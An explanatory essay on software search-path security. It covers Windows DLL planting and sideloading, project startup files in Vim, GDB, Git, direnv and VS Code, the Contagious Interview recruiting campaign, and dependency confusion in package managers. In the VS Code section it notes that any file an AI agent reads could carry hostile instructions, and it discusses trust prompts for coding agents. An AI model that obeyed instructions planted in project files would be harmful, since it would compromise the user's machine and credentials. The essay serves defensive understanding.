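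In mid-2011 Microsoft released an update for Windows Vista and Windows 7 with a stricter method, which is built into Windows 8 and later. A developer can attach flags to a single request to say which folders Windows may search, or call SetDefaultDllDirectories to set the folders for the whole program. Microsoft's *SetDefaultDllDirectories function (libloaderapi.h)* recommends at most three kinds of location:

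- the application's folder
- folders that the program has explicitly added
- the system directory

A program can restrict where Windows looks for shared libraries. Windows then searches for `extra.dll` only in the application's folder and the system directory, not in the current directory or the folders listed in PATH. The program can't return to the standard order while it is running, but it can still specify a different set of folders for a single request.

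itm4n's *Windows DLL Hijacking (Hopefully) Clarified* describes how Microsoft restricted one Windows service's library search with one line of code. From Windows Vista through Windows 8, the service looked for a missing library, and the search ended in the folders on PATH. If another vendor's installer had added a writable folder to PATH, any user of the machine could plant the library there and take over the service. Microsoft told the person who reported this that it was not a flaw in Windows, but in Windows 8.1 it added a flag that limits the search to the system directory. The service still looks for the missing library, but only in that directory.

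Restricted search is the strongest repair for a properly installed program. Its main weakness is that each developer has to adopt it, and doing so may break programs that load plug-ins from other companies. It also doesn't cover the libraries listed in the program's own file, because Windows loads those before the program can call any function. Those libraries need a separate build option, which *UnknownDLLs, API Sets and Forwarded Exports* dates to Windows 10 version 1607.

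### Which locations Microsoft defends

Researchers kept reporting planted libraries, and in 2018 Microsoft published *Triaging a DLL planting vulnerability*, which sets out the rules it used to decide which reports deserved a security fix. The rules depend on where the attacker puts the library.

| Location of the planted library | What Microsoft does | Why |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Current directory | Issues a security update | A stranger may control a document's folder |
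| Application's folder | Considers a change for the next version | Only administrators can normally write there; otherwise the attacker has to trick the user |
| Folder on PATH | Nothing; it does not count this as a vulnerability | Only administrators should be able to write there |

These rules depend mostly on who can write to each place, which is a sensible test, but Microsoft's assumptions about who can are sometimes wrong. When someone runs an installer from the Downloads folder, Windows treats that folder as the application's folder and searches it first, even though it also holds other files the user has downloaded. Microsoft says that an installer should create a randomly named temporary folder and work from there, but it classes the problem as social engineering because the user has to be tricked into saving a malicious library and running a program from the same folder.

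The assumption about PATH is also doubtful. Folders created at the top level of a Windows drive let any logged-in user add files, and itm4n often saw companies install software in such folders. Some installers then add the folder to PATH. Microsoft treats a writable folder on PATH as a serious flaw, but attributes it to the folder's permissions rather than to the program that searched it. That determines who should fix the problem, but restricting the program's search would protect the user whether or not anyone corrected the folder.

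Microsoft also added PreferSystem32, an option that makes Windows search the system directory before the application's folder, in a 2017 update to Windows 10. Whoever starts a program has to request it. Howard wrote in 2003 that Windows Server 2003 already searched in this order, but Microsoft's documentation puts the application's folder first. Like SafeDllSearchMode, PreferSystem32 protects only libraries that exist in the system directory, so it makes no difference to a library that only the application supplies.

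### Sideloading

In sideloading, an attacker delivers a legitimate program and a malicious library to the victim's machine in the same folder, then starts the program. Some security companies use the term only for attacks on one Windows feature.

Check Point Research reviewed several dozen campaigns that MITRE had catalogued over about ten years and found that just over half used this simple bundle. Most of the attackers worked for governments. Of the 24 programs Check Point listed as examples, 8 came from security products, including ones by Kaspersky, Avast and ESET. The review covers only campaigns that researchers noticed and wrote up, so the proportion shows which form of sideloading is common among known attackers, but not how often sideloading happens overall.

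The attacker usually wants to avoid detection. The hostile code runs inside the process of a well-known program, so security software that judges programs by reputation may leave it alone. If the program starts regularly, the hostile library runs each time.

Changes to the search order can't stop this attack. SafeDllSearchMode and SetDefaultDllDirectories both rely on the application's folder being trustworthy, but here the attacker chose the folder and its contents. A full path built from the program's own location would lead to the same hostile file. PreferSystem32 could help only if the hostile library had the same name as one in the system directory, and an attacker can pick a program that needs a library not found there.

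### Signature checks

A digital signature lets a program check who made a library, wherever the file is stored. Windows has a flag that makes it reject unsigned libraries, and a stricter check can require a particular signer. Microsoft used this stricter check to block an attack that itm4n describes, in which an ordinary user could make a fully privileged Windows service load any library from the system directory. The service now loads only libraries that Microsoft has signed.

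That was easy for Microsoft, which signs its own libraries and controls the service. Other developers may need libraries that nobody has signed, including some of Microsoft's. Check Point built a demonstration for developers who don't want to deal with a certificate authority. The developer signs the library with a private key and puts the matching certificate inside the program, which then loads only libraries that pass the check. An attacker could remove the check from the program, but the altered file would lose the good reputation that made the original useful to the attacker.

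Of the four fixes, only signature checks address sideloading, and only in programs that perform them. Check Point concluded that "the practical methods are not airtight, and the airtight methods are not practical", since a complete solution would need nearly every vendor to sign and verify its libraries. Even then, versions released before the vendor added the check would remain in circulation, and an attacker who supplies the program could choose one of those.

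## Project startup files in editors, debuggers and Git

Many programming tools look for configuration in the user's working folder on purpose, whereas hardly any Windows developer wanted a word processor to load code from the folder of the document it opened. An editor finds the project's indentation settings there, a debugger finds scripts that display the project's data clearly, and Git finds the project's history. Coding agents read project files for much the same reason, so these tools are their closest precedents.

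Project startup files would be useless if programs stopped searching the working folder, so the maintainers needed other defences. Some limited what a project file could contain, where it could be, or who could own it. Others asked the user to approve either one version of a file or a whole folder.

### Restricting what a file may say

Vim, a text editor from 1991, has two kinds of project file. One is a startup file, named `.vimrc` or `.exrc`, which Vim reads from the current directory when it starts if the user has turned on the `exrc` option. The file uses the same language as the user's personal startup file, so it can do nearly anything, including run shell commands. Vim's manual advises against turning the option on and gives the example of a downloaded package that contains a hostile startup file.

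For people who still want the feature, a second option, `secure`, makes Vim refuse the most dangerous commands in that file, such as those that write files or run shell commands. On Unix, though, Vim applies the restriction only if another user owns the file. The rule suited shared computers, where the danger was a file left by somebody else. But files from a cloned repository or unpacked archive normally belong to the person who cloned or unpacked them, so `secure` doesn't restrict a stranger's startup file that arrives this way.

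The second kind of project file is an ordinary text file with a modeline, a line near the start or end that sets editor options for that file, such as the width of a tab. SC Magazine's *Vim and Neovim developers fix RCE flaw caused by failed sandbox check* notes that modelines are on by default in both Vim and its offshoot Neovim. A modeline is much weaker than a startup file because it can only set options, but some options hold a small piece of code, such as code that works out which lines to fold out of sight. Vim runs that code in a sandbox, a mode that blocks commands that could affect anything outside the editor.

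In 2019 the researcher Armin Razmjou found a gap in Vim's sandbox. Vim's `:source!` command reads a file and acts on its contents as if the user had typed them, and Red Hat's *CVE-2019-12735* explains that the command did not check whether it was running in the sandbox. Opening a specially written text file could therefore run an attacker's commands. The flaw affected Vim before version 8.1.1365 and Neovim before 0.3.6, according to the *CVE-2019-12735* entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The attack worked only if modelines were on, and Red Hat says they are off by default for root.

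The repair added the missing check to that one command. Vim's next patch stopped modelines from setting options that contain code, unless the user turns on a new option called `modelineexpr`. The second change is better because the sandbox depends on developers remembering to add a check to every dangerous command. They have since missed others. Vulners' *vim* describes another sandbox escape through three options and a function that lacked proper checks.

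Restricting a project file to permitted settings works well for settings like tab width, where no value can start a program. If a permitted setting can hold code or the name of a program to run, the protection depends on how well that setting is checked.

### Listing safe locations

GDB, the GNU debugger, lets a programmer pause a running program and look at its data. It can also automatically load scripts, including a startup file called `.gdbinit` in the current directory and files stored beside the program or library being examined, with matching names. A library might come with a script that shows a complicated table as rows and columns instead of as raw memory.

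These scripts can run commands, and programmers often debug files that came from somebody else. *Security restriction for auto-loading*, part of the manual for AMD's version of GDB, gives the example of files submitted by an application's user. If a user reports a crash and sends in a copy of the program's folder, a developer might open the program in GDB to find the cause, and a script in that folder could run before the developer has looked at anything.

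In 2012 GDB's maintainers added the auto-load safe path, a list of directories from which GDB may load files that the user didn't ask for. By default it contains only two of GDB's own directories. If GDB finds a script anywhere else, it prints a warning and doesn't load it. GDB's *Auto-loading safe path* explains that the list is for system directories that only the superuser can write to, though users can add their own source directories in the startup file in their home directory. The list works like the restricted library search on Windows, except that each user can extend it.

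Within weeks, the new rule triggered a warning that "really surprised" one of GDB's own developers, who was debugging GDB itself. In a message archived by Sourceware (2012), the developer describes having read the manual and concluded that nothing had changed. The developer had assumed it was enough to turn on the existing setting that allowed local startup files, but the directory also had to be on the safe path. The developer accepted the security argument and asked only for clearer documentation.

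People who know less about GDB have to rely on the warning. *Auto-loading safe path problem with GDB*, a short note on the physics laboratory CERN's code-sharing site, calls the warning "a disturbing warning, to be understood". GDB had declined to load a display script for the standard C++ library, installed under `/usr/local`. Ordinary users can't usually write there, so this was probably a false alarm.

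GDB's warning shows the exact line to add to allow that file, and another to turn the protection off completely. Adding either line takes the same effort, but only the second prevents warnings about other files. Go's maintainers handled a similar choice better, since the easiest exception to their rule covers a single place in one program.

A list of safe locations also can't help anyone decide whether to trust a new project. It suits scripts that come with the system because they stay in the same few directories for years. Developers clone projects wherever they like, and if they add a parent folder to the list to avoid repeated warnings, every later clone in that folder is trusted too.

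### Checking ownership

Every Git repository contains a hidden folder called `.git`, which holds the project's history, Git's configuration for that repository, and Git's own hooks. The configuration can name programs for Git to start, and the hooks are scripts that Git runs. When someone clones a repository, Git copies the history but not the configuration or hooks, and the user's own copy of Git writes a new configuration file. A stranger can therefore put any code in a project but can't decide what Git itself will run on the computers of people who clone it.

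Git doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository, which is probably the most effective protection described in this section. It also means that teams can't share hooks by committing them in the default directory, `.git/hooks`, so each developer has to install them. Vendors of coding agents chose instead to let teams commit hooks with the project.

Git was still vulnerable because of how it searches for the `.git` folder. A developer may be working several folders deep, so Git looks in the current folder, then in the one above it, and so on up to the top of the disk, and uses the first `.git` it finds. On a shared Windows computer, anyone who could write to the top of the drive could create a `.git` folder there. A Git command run outside any repository would then search upwards, find the planted folder and apply its configuration (GCVE, 2022).

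The victim didn't need to type a Git command. Some programmers install an add-on that runs Git each time their command prompt appears, to show the state of the repository. According to GCVE, users of posh-git, one such add-on for the Windows shell PowerShell, were vulnerable "simply by starting a PowerShell". GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) urged everyone to upgrade, especially people who used Git for Windows or shared a machine with others.

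The fix for CVE-2022-24765, released in April 2022, made Git check who owns a repository's folder when it finds one. If the owner is a different user, Git stops with an error. People who want to use the folder anyway can list it under the `safe.directory` setting. Git ignores that setting in the repository's own configuration, since otherwise an attacker could mark their own folder as safe.

Most people never noticed the rule on a personal computer, but it caused trouble in containers, which are isolated environments with their own user accounts. An automated build often fetches the code under one account and then runs the build as root inside a container. Git would not run because the code's owner and the current user were different accounts, even though everything belonged to the same team. GitHub's checkout action, which fetches a project's code for automated builds, failed in container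 jobs until GitHub released a corrected version.

The error also appeared where nobody expected Git to be involved. Go's build command had started running Git the month before, to record in each program which version of the code it came from. In a container where Git rejected the folder, `go build` also failed, with a message that gave little more than a numerical status code.

Listing each folder worked poorly for build systems, which may create a folder with a new name for every job. Git's next release, two days after the first, accepted a wildcard for `safe.directory` that approves every folder, which turns the check off. Debian's *CVE-2022-24765* lists that change as an opt-out, alongside two fixes for bugs that the original fix had introduced. The wildcard is reasonable in a container that runs one job for one team and is then deleted. On a shared computer, it exposes whoever sets it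 to the original flaw again, and a developer who finds the setting on a help forum may not know which case applies.

The check also had a gap because Git looked at the owner of the project's outer folder but not the owner of the `.git` folder inside it. If an administrator working as root entered a shared temporary directory owned by root, the check would pass even if another user had created a repository there. This flaw became CVE-2022-29187, and CIRCL's *CVE-2022-29187 (GCVE-0-2022-29187)* lists several affected versions that already contained the first fix. Git's maintainers then extended the check to the inner folder.

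Even when it works correctly, an ownership check shows only which account on the computer owns the files, not who wrote them. If a developer unpacks a stranger's archive that includes a `.git` folder, the developer becomes the folder's owner and Git accepts its configuration. Git's manual warns against running Git commands in such a folder and recommends first making a clean clone, which doesn't copy the configuration. The same check wouldn't help a coding agent, because the developer owns every file in a fresh clone, including any hostile ones.

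### Tying approval to content

direnv is a small program that changes a shell's environment variables when the user enters a project's folder and restores them when the user leaves. It takes its instructions from a file called `.envrc`, which is a shell script and can run any command. Without some protection, as direnv's manual explains, any repository a user downloaded could "wipe your hard drive once you `cd` into it", `cd` being the command for moving into a folder.

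direnv blocks every new `.envrc` until the user types `direnv allow`. It then stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's location and contents. Each time the user enters the folder, direnv computes the hash again and runs the file only if it matches. If a developer allows a project's file on Monday, and on Thursday pulls in a colleague's commit that alters one character of it, direnv blocks the file again.

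Approving a file's content leaves an attacker far fewer options than approving a person or a folder. If someone publishes a harmless file, waits for people to approve it, and then swaps in a hostile one, the approval no longer applies. The same is true if an attacker changes the file using an honest maintainer's stolen account. Neovim's developers later chose the same method for per-directory startup files, replacing a check on who owned the file with a check on its content.

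direnv makes an exception for users who edit the file themselves. The older manual that Debian carries says that `direnv edit` opens the file in a text editor and allows it automatically if it has changed, on the assumption that somebody who has just written the new text doesn't need to be asked about it.

The hash covers only the `.envrc` file, which can load other files. According to direnv's manual, direnv doesn't check a second `.envrc` loaded through the `source_env` function. The short `.envrc` recommended by devenv, a tool for setting up development environments, shows both this problem and a good way to handle it. One line downloads a script from the web and states the hash the script should have, so the approval effectively covers the script as well. The next line calls devenv, which reads its own configuration files from the project. A later commit could change those files without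 altering the `.envrc`, and the approval would still stand.

An approval like this can also lapse too often. Most changes to a project file are harmless, and a developer who has allowed twenty of them is unlikely to study the next one. devenv describes the step as a way "to ensure you've reviewed the content", but direnv can only check that the user typed the command. It displays a message that the file is blocked, with instructions for unblocking it, but doesn't show what changed since the last approval. A diff would make the review far quicker, particularly for a long file.

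### Asking once per folder

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's free code editor. A project can store settings for it in a folder called `.vscode`. These can include tasks, which are commands a team runs often, such as the one that compiles the code. A project can set a task to start whenever somebody opens the project's folder.

In mid-2021 Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code, which asks users whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a new folder. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) quoted Microsoft's plans for the editor that year, which aimed to make it safe to clone a repository and read its code "without any unauthorized code execution". Most developers probably assumed they could already do this safely.

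Microsoft lets Visual Studio Code users decide whether to trust a project, rather than trying to detect hostile ones. *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious, where it came from, or whether the user means to contribute to it. The user knows where the code came from, and the post gives examples of how the answer might vary by source: "probably ok" for code from your own company, "depends" for code from a friend, and "definitely not" for code from a random person on the internet.

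If the user says no, the editor opens the folder in Restricted Mode. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the current documentation, lists what that turns off:

| Feature | How a project could misuse it | In Restricted Mode |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AI agents | Any file that an agent reads could contain hostile instructions | Off |
| Terminal | A shell may run files that it finds in the folder | Blocked, unless the user has changed a setting |
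| Tasks | The project supplies the command | The editor won't run them, or even list them |
| Debugging | Starting a debugger runs programs | Off |
| Project settings | Some contain the path of a program to run | The editor ignores the risky ones |
| Extensions | Most run code, and some take settings from the project | Off, unless the extension's author has declared support |

In VS Code's Restricted Mode, users can still read and edit the code, so they can reasonably decline to trust a project if they are unsure about it. GDB similarly lets programmers debug without loading the extra scripts. Restricted Mode goes further because Microsoft checked each of the editor's features for ways a project might use it to run code. Microsoft had to leave the same checks on extensions to their thousands of authors, and it warns in its documentation that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

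Answering yes, by contrast, turns on everything in the table for the folder and all its subfolders. The editor records only the folder's location, so the answer also covers whatever the project's authors add later. Users can also trust a parent folder, and the documentation suggests keeping trusted repositories together in one. Anything cloned into that folder afterwards is trusted from the start. A button for trusting the parent folder used to sit next to the ordinary trust button, but Microsoft removed it in June 2026 because it was easy to select by mistake (Visual Studio Code, 2026, notes for version 1.126).

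The same release changed when users decide whether to trust a folder. For five years, a dialog had asked them as soon as they opened a new folder, when they were most impatient to start and could not yet look at any files. New folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner, and users can trust the folder once they have read enough to decide.

Claude Code and Codex also ask about a new folder before applying some of its settings. Since December 2025, the Zed editor has waited for the user to trust a new project before applying its settings or starting the language servers and MCP servers that those settings configure.

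### Cursor's choice of default

Cursor is built on VS Code's code and includes Workspace Trust, but ships with it off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) showed that if a repository contained a task set to start when the folder opened, Cursor ran it without asking as soon as a developer opened the project. By default, VS Code blocked the same task until the user trusted the folder. Oasis noted that developers' laptops often hold keys to cloud services and automated build systems.

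Cursor told Oasis that users could turn the feature on, and promised new guidance. It had already explained in *Agent Security* that the feature was off by default because Restricted Mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for", and had recommended a basic text editor for repositories that users did not trust. A year later, the feature was still off by default and Cursor's documentation still gave the same advice. The documentation also told organisations that they could enforce the setting through the software they use to manage employees' machines.

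Cursor's argument has some merit. People install an AI editor to use the AI, and nearly all of them will click through a prompt that blocks the agent. VS Code turns its agents off in Restricted Mode too. But the advice to use another editor helps only people who already suspect the repository, and they are not the ones most at risk. Workspace Trust, if enabled, would have given unsuspecting users at least one chance to stop. Cursor could also have left Workspace Trust off and still blocked automatic tasks, which have little to do with AI features.

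### Contagious Interview

A prompt stops an attack only if some people refuse it, and one group of attackers works hard to get developers to accept. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes a campaign, active since at least December 2022, in which attackers approach developers while posing as recruiters for cryptocurrency or AI companies. They hold technical discussions, then set a coding exercise in a repository on an ordinary site such as GitHub. The Hacker News' *StoatWaffle Malware* (2026) attributes the campaign to North Korea and dates its use of VS Code tasks to December 2025.

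The candidate clones the repository and opens it in VS Code, which asks whether to trust the authors. If the candidate agrees, the editor runs a task from the project, and the task downloads a program that gives the attackers control of the computer. Trend Micro notes that the victim doesn't have to do anything after that one click. The attackers then look for passwords, signing keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News reports that in some cases they targeted founders, chief technology officers and senior engineers.

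The prompt worked as Microsoft had designed it, but for the candidates, saying no meant giving up the job. Restricted Mode blocks the terminal, the debugger and tasks, so nobody could finish a normal coding exercise in it. The prompt also asked whether the candidates trusted the authors, and they had spent days or weeks talking to people who seemed to be those authors.

Antivirus software offered little backup protection. Google Cloud describes a hostile task file from a fake coding challenge that security programs failed to detect for several days after its first submission to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. A task that downloads and runs something looks normal because ordinary projects often do the same.

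Microsoft responded in Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) by turning automatic tasks off by default, so trusting a folder no longer starts them. Abstract Security, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, says that a project's own settings can't turn them back on, and that the editor now gives a second warning if a newly opened folder contains such a task. A developer can therefore trust a folder to use the debugger without also agreeing to run a command they have never seen.

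The change doesn't help a candidate who follows instructions to run the project by hand, which is how the campaign worked before it started using VS Code tasks. For that case, Microsoft recommends doing coding tests in a disposable virtual machine with no access to an employer's systems, a precaution that doesn't depend on judging the recruiter correctly.

### Evidence on warnings and prompts

People often heed browser security warnings, although security specialists often say that nobody reads them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest early field study, used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from their users to measure how people responded to more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's encryption, they continued past a third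 of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's.

Most people turned back from most kinds of warning, but similar warnings in Firefox and Chrome got very different results. Part of the reason may be that Firefox remembered a user's exception, while Chrome made users who had already decided to continue click through again on each later visit. The figures don't measure whether people read or understood the warnings. Technical knowledge didn't reliably make people more careful. Among Firefox users, those on Linux continued more often than those on Windows.

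A browser shows a malware warning only when a site is on a list of suspected dangerous sites, so the warning gives the user new information and is usually right. VS Code's original trust dialog, by contrast, appeared for every unfamiliar folder, and nearly all of those were harmless. Developers who clicked yes a hundred times were either right each time or never learned of a mistake.

The permission lists that Android used to show before installing an app are a closer match for trust prompts, because they appeared for good and bad apps alike. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The participants were not developers, and an app's permissions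 are harder to interpret than a question about who wrote some code. Still, 17% is probably a better guide than the browser figures to how many people consider a trust prompt that appears every time.

Even people who read a trust prompt carefully may lack the information to answer it. The Hacker News also describes an attack on Neutralinojs, an open-source project, in which attackers took over a long-standing contributor's account and used it to add hostile code to four repositories. A developer asked whether to trust that project's authors could have looked them up, found years of honest work, and said yes.

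Prompts help even if not everyone reads them. Before Workspace Trust, and in Cursor afterwards, an attacker only had to get somebody to open a folder. With a prompt, the attacker also has to get that person to approve it. The people behind Contagious Interview staged entire recruitment processes partly to get that kind of cooperation, and few attackers will go to so much trouble for each victim. A prompt also protects people who are just looking, such as a maintainer who opens a stranger's proposed change to see what it does. They have no strong reason to approve the folder as long as they can still read the code after declining.

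That last condition is harder for a coding agent to meet. Someone who declines to trust a folder in VS Code loses the agent but can still use the editor, while someone who declines in a tool that is little more than an agent may have nothing left to use. That gives them much the same incentive to agree as the job candidates had. The vendor can reduce that pressure by letting the agent read an untrusted project while ignoring the project's hooks, servers and permissions, and by asking about each of those when the user first needs it.

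## Dependency confusion and pinning names to sources

An attacker who plants a task in a repository needs somebody to open the folder, but one who targets a package manager may only need to know a package's name. Package managers download the libraries a project uses, usually by name, from a registry, a server that stores packages (Python's documentation calls it an index). Anyone can publish on the main public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and many companies also run a private registry for their own code. If a build searches both, a stranger can publish a package on the public registry with the same name as a company's internal library and may get it installed instead. This attack is called dependency confusion. SLSA (2024), a project that writes security standards for software builds, attributes it to package managers that identify packages by name alone.

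### Why the larger number wins

Unix shells and Windows search a list of places in order and take the first match. pip, Python's standard package manager, has no such order. Its procedure, as described by Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, a proposal to change Python's packaging standards, is roughly this:

1. List every file available under the name, from every registry the user has configured.
2. If the project has recorded hashes for its packages, drop any file that doesn't match one.
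3. Drop files that don't suit the computer or the version of Python.
4. Choose the best of the remaining files, normally the one with the highest version number, regardless of which registry it came from.

A participant in *PEP 708*, the forum discussion of that proposal, traced the procedure to an assumption that all registries are equivalent. That assumption makes sense for mirrors, which are copies of the same registry kept for reliability. If one mirror is out of date, the newest version on any of them is the right one. But a company's private registry is not a copy of PyPI, and the same name can refer to different packages on each.

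Suppose a company called Larkfield keeps an internal library, `larkfield-invoices`, on its private registry. The latest version is 2.3.0, and Larkfield's projects ask for version 2.0 or later. Nobody has registered the name on PyPI, so a stranger publishes a package there under that name and numbers it 90.0.0. What Larkfield's next build installs depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result |
| :- | :- |
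| Highest version on any registry | The stranger's 90.0.0 |
| First registry that has the name, private registry first | Larkfield's 2.3.0 |
| First registry that has the name, PyPI first | The stranger's 90.0.0 |
| Name pinned to the private registry | Larkfield's 2.3.0 |
| Stop if unrelated registries both have the name | Nothing, and an error message |

Under pip's rule, the highest version number takes precedence, and publishers choose their own version numbers. Larkfield can't protect its library by renumbering it 91.0.0, because the stranger can publish 92.0.0. Restricting projects to versions below 3.0 doesn't help either, since the stranger can publish 2.9.9. A version number puts one author's releases in order but doesn't identify the author. *PEP 766*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, calls pip's rule "version priority" and points out that it gives users no way to prefer a registry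 they trust more.

### Birsan's disclosure

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against some of the world's largest technology companies. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), Birsan noticed that the dependencies listed in one of PayPal's public projects included private PayPal packages whose names did not exist on npm. Few companies had any reason to keep library names secret. Infosec Institute reports that other names came from internal packages that companies had published by accident and from posts on internet forums, and that Apple, Yelp and Tesla were among the companies exposed.

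Birsan published harmless packages under such names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby. The code ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Uber. Duo says the companies had permitted the tests and paid $130,000 in rewards. The largest single payments were $40,000, according to Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal*.

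Afterwards, the organisations fixed their own configurations one repository or build at a time, as CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* describes. With pip, they could replace the option that adds a private registry alongside PyPI with one that uses only the private registry. That registry then has to supply public packages too, often by fetching them from PyPI, and it needs a rule for choosing between a private and a public package with the same name.

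pip's own rule stayed the same. The public catalogue of security flaws already had an entry for the option that adds registries, which Arcjet's *What is a dependency confusion attack?* identifies as CVE-2018-20225, but pip's maintainers considered the behaviour intended. Each company therefore had to find every affected build, and anyone who later started a project with the old option made a new one.

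### PyTorch's nightly builds

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, publishes test builds every night on its own registry. In 2022 these builds depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which existed only on that registry. PyTorch had designed the registry for use alongside PyPI, where nobody had claimed the name `torchtriton`.

In late December, someone published a malicious `torchtriton` on PyPI. PyTorch told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to remove it immediately. The stable releases were not affected. Bitdefender reports that the program collected user names, environment variables and files from the user's home directory, including the folder that holds SSH login keys, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. The uploader later denied any malicious intent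 and said they had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022), but demonstrating a flaw does not require copying strangers' login keys.

Pip gives no registry precedence, so it presumably installed the malicious copy because of its version number. PyTorch explained this more loosely, in a statement quoted by Sophos, by saying that "the PyPI index takes precedence".

PyTorch renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and took over the old name on PyPI, which protected only that name. The victims had installed PyTorch in the ordinary way, 22 months after Birsan's disclosure.

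### Names that include an owner

A registry can prevent two publishers from using the same package name by making the publisher part of the name. On npm, a package name can include a scope, so Larkfield could call its library `@larkfield/invoices`. Only the holder of the `@larkfield` scope can publish under it on the public registry. Larkfield can also add a line to each project's npm settings that sends every request for that scope to its private registry.

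Larkfield needs both measures, as Arcjet explains. If it uses the scope only privately and one machine lacks the setting, that machine will ask the public registry for `@larkfield/invoices`, and a stranger may have registered the scope there. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports 525 scoped packages in its dataset. A manual check of a sample of these confirmed several cases of dependency confusion, including `@swiggy-private/analytics`, which targeted the food delivery company Swiggy. Scopes are also optional, so they don't protect the many internal libraries that still have plain names.

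Maven, a package manager for Java, requires every package to have a group name, conventionally the owner's web domain written backwards, such as `com.larkfield`. Maven Central, the main public registry, asks publishers to prove that they control the domain or a corresponding GitHub account (Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues, *Supply Chain Insecurity*, 2026). While Larkfield keeps its domain, a stranger can't publish there under `com.larkfield`. This protects everyone who uses Maven Central, including people who don't know about dependency confusion. But if Larkfield lets the domain expire, whoever buys it can pass the same check.

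A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Dependency Confusion* (2021) pointed out that Go has an advantage because its package names are usually addresses, such as a path on GitHub. The name gives the package's location, so two registries can't both supply a package under the same name.

### Maps from names to registries

Renaming hundreds of existing packages takes a lot of work. Namespace pinning lets a company keep its current names by specifying in advance which source may supply a given name or group of names.

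NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET, offers this as package source mapping, which *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) lists among the responses to Birsan's attack. A project's settings assign name patterns to registries. Larkfield could send every name beginning with `Larkfield.` to its private registry and everything else to the public one. If two patterns match a name, NuGet uses the more specific one. If none matches, the installation fails. A stranger can still publish version 90.0.0, but NuGet never checks the public registry for that package. Developers have to turn the feature on and keep the map complete.

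Bundler, which installs libraries for Ruby projects, already let developers declare a source for individual libraries, but a declaration didn't cover the library's own dependencies. Suppose a project declared that its private library A came from the company's registry, and A needed a private library B that the project's file didn't mention. Bundler could choose B by version number and take a stranger's copy from the public registry (CVE-2020-36327). Since a fix in 2021, Bundler looks for B in the source declared for A. Loading a Windows library by its full path has the same gap, because the path doesn't apply to the other libraries it needs.

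### uv's first-index rule

uv is a newer Python package manager from the company Astral. By default, it searches registries in the order the user lists them, with PyPI last. Astral's *Package indexes* explains that uv stops at the first registry that has the package and considers only the versions there. Larkfield's build would install 2.3.0 without ever considering 90.0.0. Users can still choose pip's behaviour, but they have to select an option called `unsafe-best-match`.

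In the *PEP 708* discussion, one participant reported "significant demand" for uv to behave more like pip, which led uv's developers to add an alternative. The demand is understandable, because some projects publish on PyPI and put builds for particular processors or graphics cards on a second registry, and their users want the best match from both. But when those users change the option, they lose uv's protection even for packages unrelated to the second registry.

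The safety of a search order also depends on when the tool moves on to the next registry. Blue explains in *Make uv's first-index strategy more secure by default* that uv used to try the next registry if it failed to log in to the private one. An expired password could therefore lead uv to install a stranger's package from PyPI. uv now normally stops when a registry refuses access, but continues if the registry reports that the package doesn't exist.

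Some private registries, including GitLab's, pass requests on to a public registry if the user hasn't logged in. uv might then receive a public package from what looks like the private address. uv has a setting that makes it log in every time.

No single registry order works for every combination of packages, either. *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants one package from registry X and another from registry Y, when each registry also has a malicious copy of the other package. Whichever registry comes first, the user gets one malicious package. Pinning each package name to the right registry solves this, and uv supports that too.

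uv reads those pins from the project's own configuration file, so anyone who can change that file can change where a package comes from. This is fine when a company pins its own packages, but it gives no protection to someone who clones a stranger's project.

### Python's two proposals

Stufft's PEP 708 proposed that when pip finds the same package name on several remote registries, it should report an error instead of choosing one, unless there is evidence that the packages belong together. Similarly, Go won't run a program it finds in the current directory.

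The evidence could come from a registry's operator, who could declare that a package there extended a particular package on PyPI. It could also come from the project's owner, who could list everywhere the project was published. pip would accept the owner's list only if it matched across every registry that had a package with that name. Otherwise, a stranger who had registered `larkfield-invoices` on PyPI could declare that it was the same project as Larkfield's. Users could also override the check by choosing a source themselves.

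Paul Moore, who decided on the proposal for the Python community, accepted it provisionally in 2023. Final approval required working versions in PyPI, another registry and pip. PyPI added the feature in 2024, but the volunteer working on pip gave up. In *Proposal*, the forum discussion that led to the proposal's rejection in April 2026, a PyPI administrator counted 880 entries in the new field. Of these, 813 pointed to a project's source code and only 13 to another registry, 7 of them from one user.

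The design needed registries, package managers and project owners to act together, and none had much reason to go first, because the information was useful only once registries published it and pip or uv used it. Moore hoped that a search order like uv's would do better, since one package manager can adopt it alone. Another participant objected that each affected user would have to configure it, whereas PEP 708 could have protected people automatically. Both had a point, but uv's rule was already protecting people. In January, *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion* (Ashutosh0x, 2026) proposed a similar option for pip that would have left the highest-version rule as the default.

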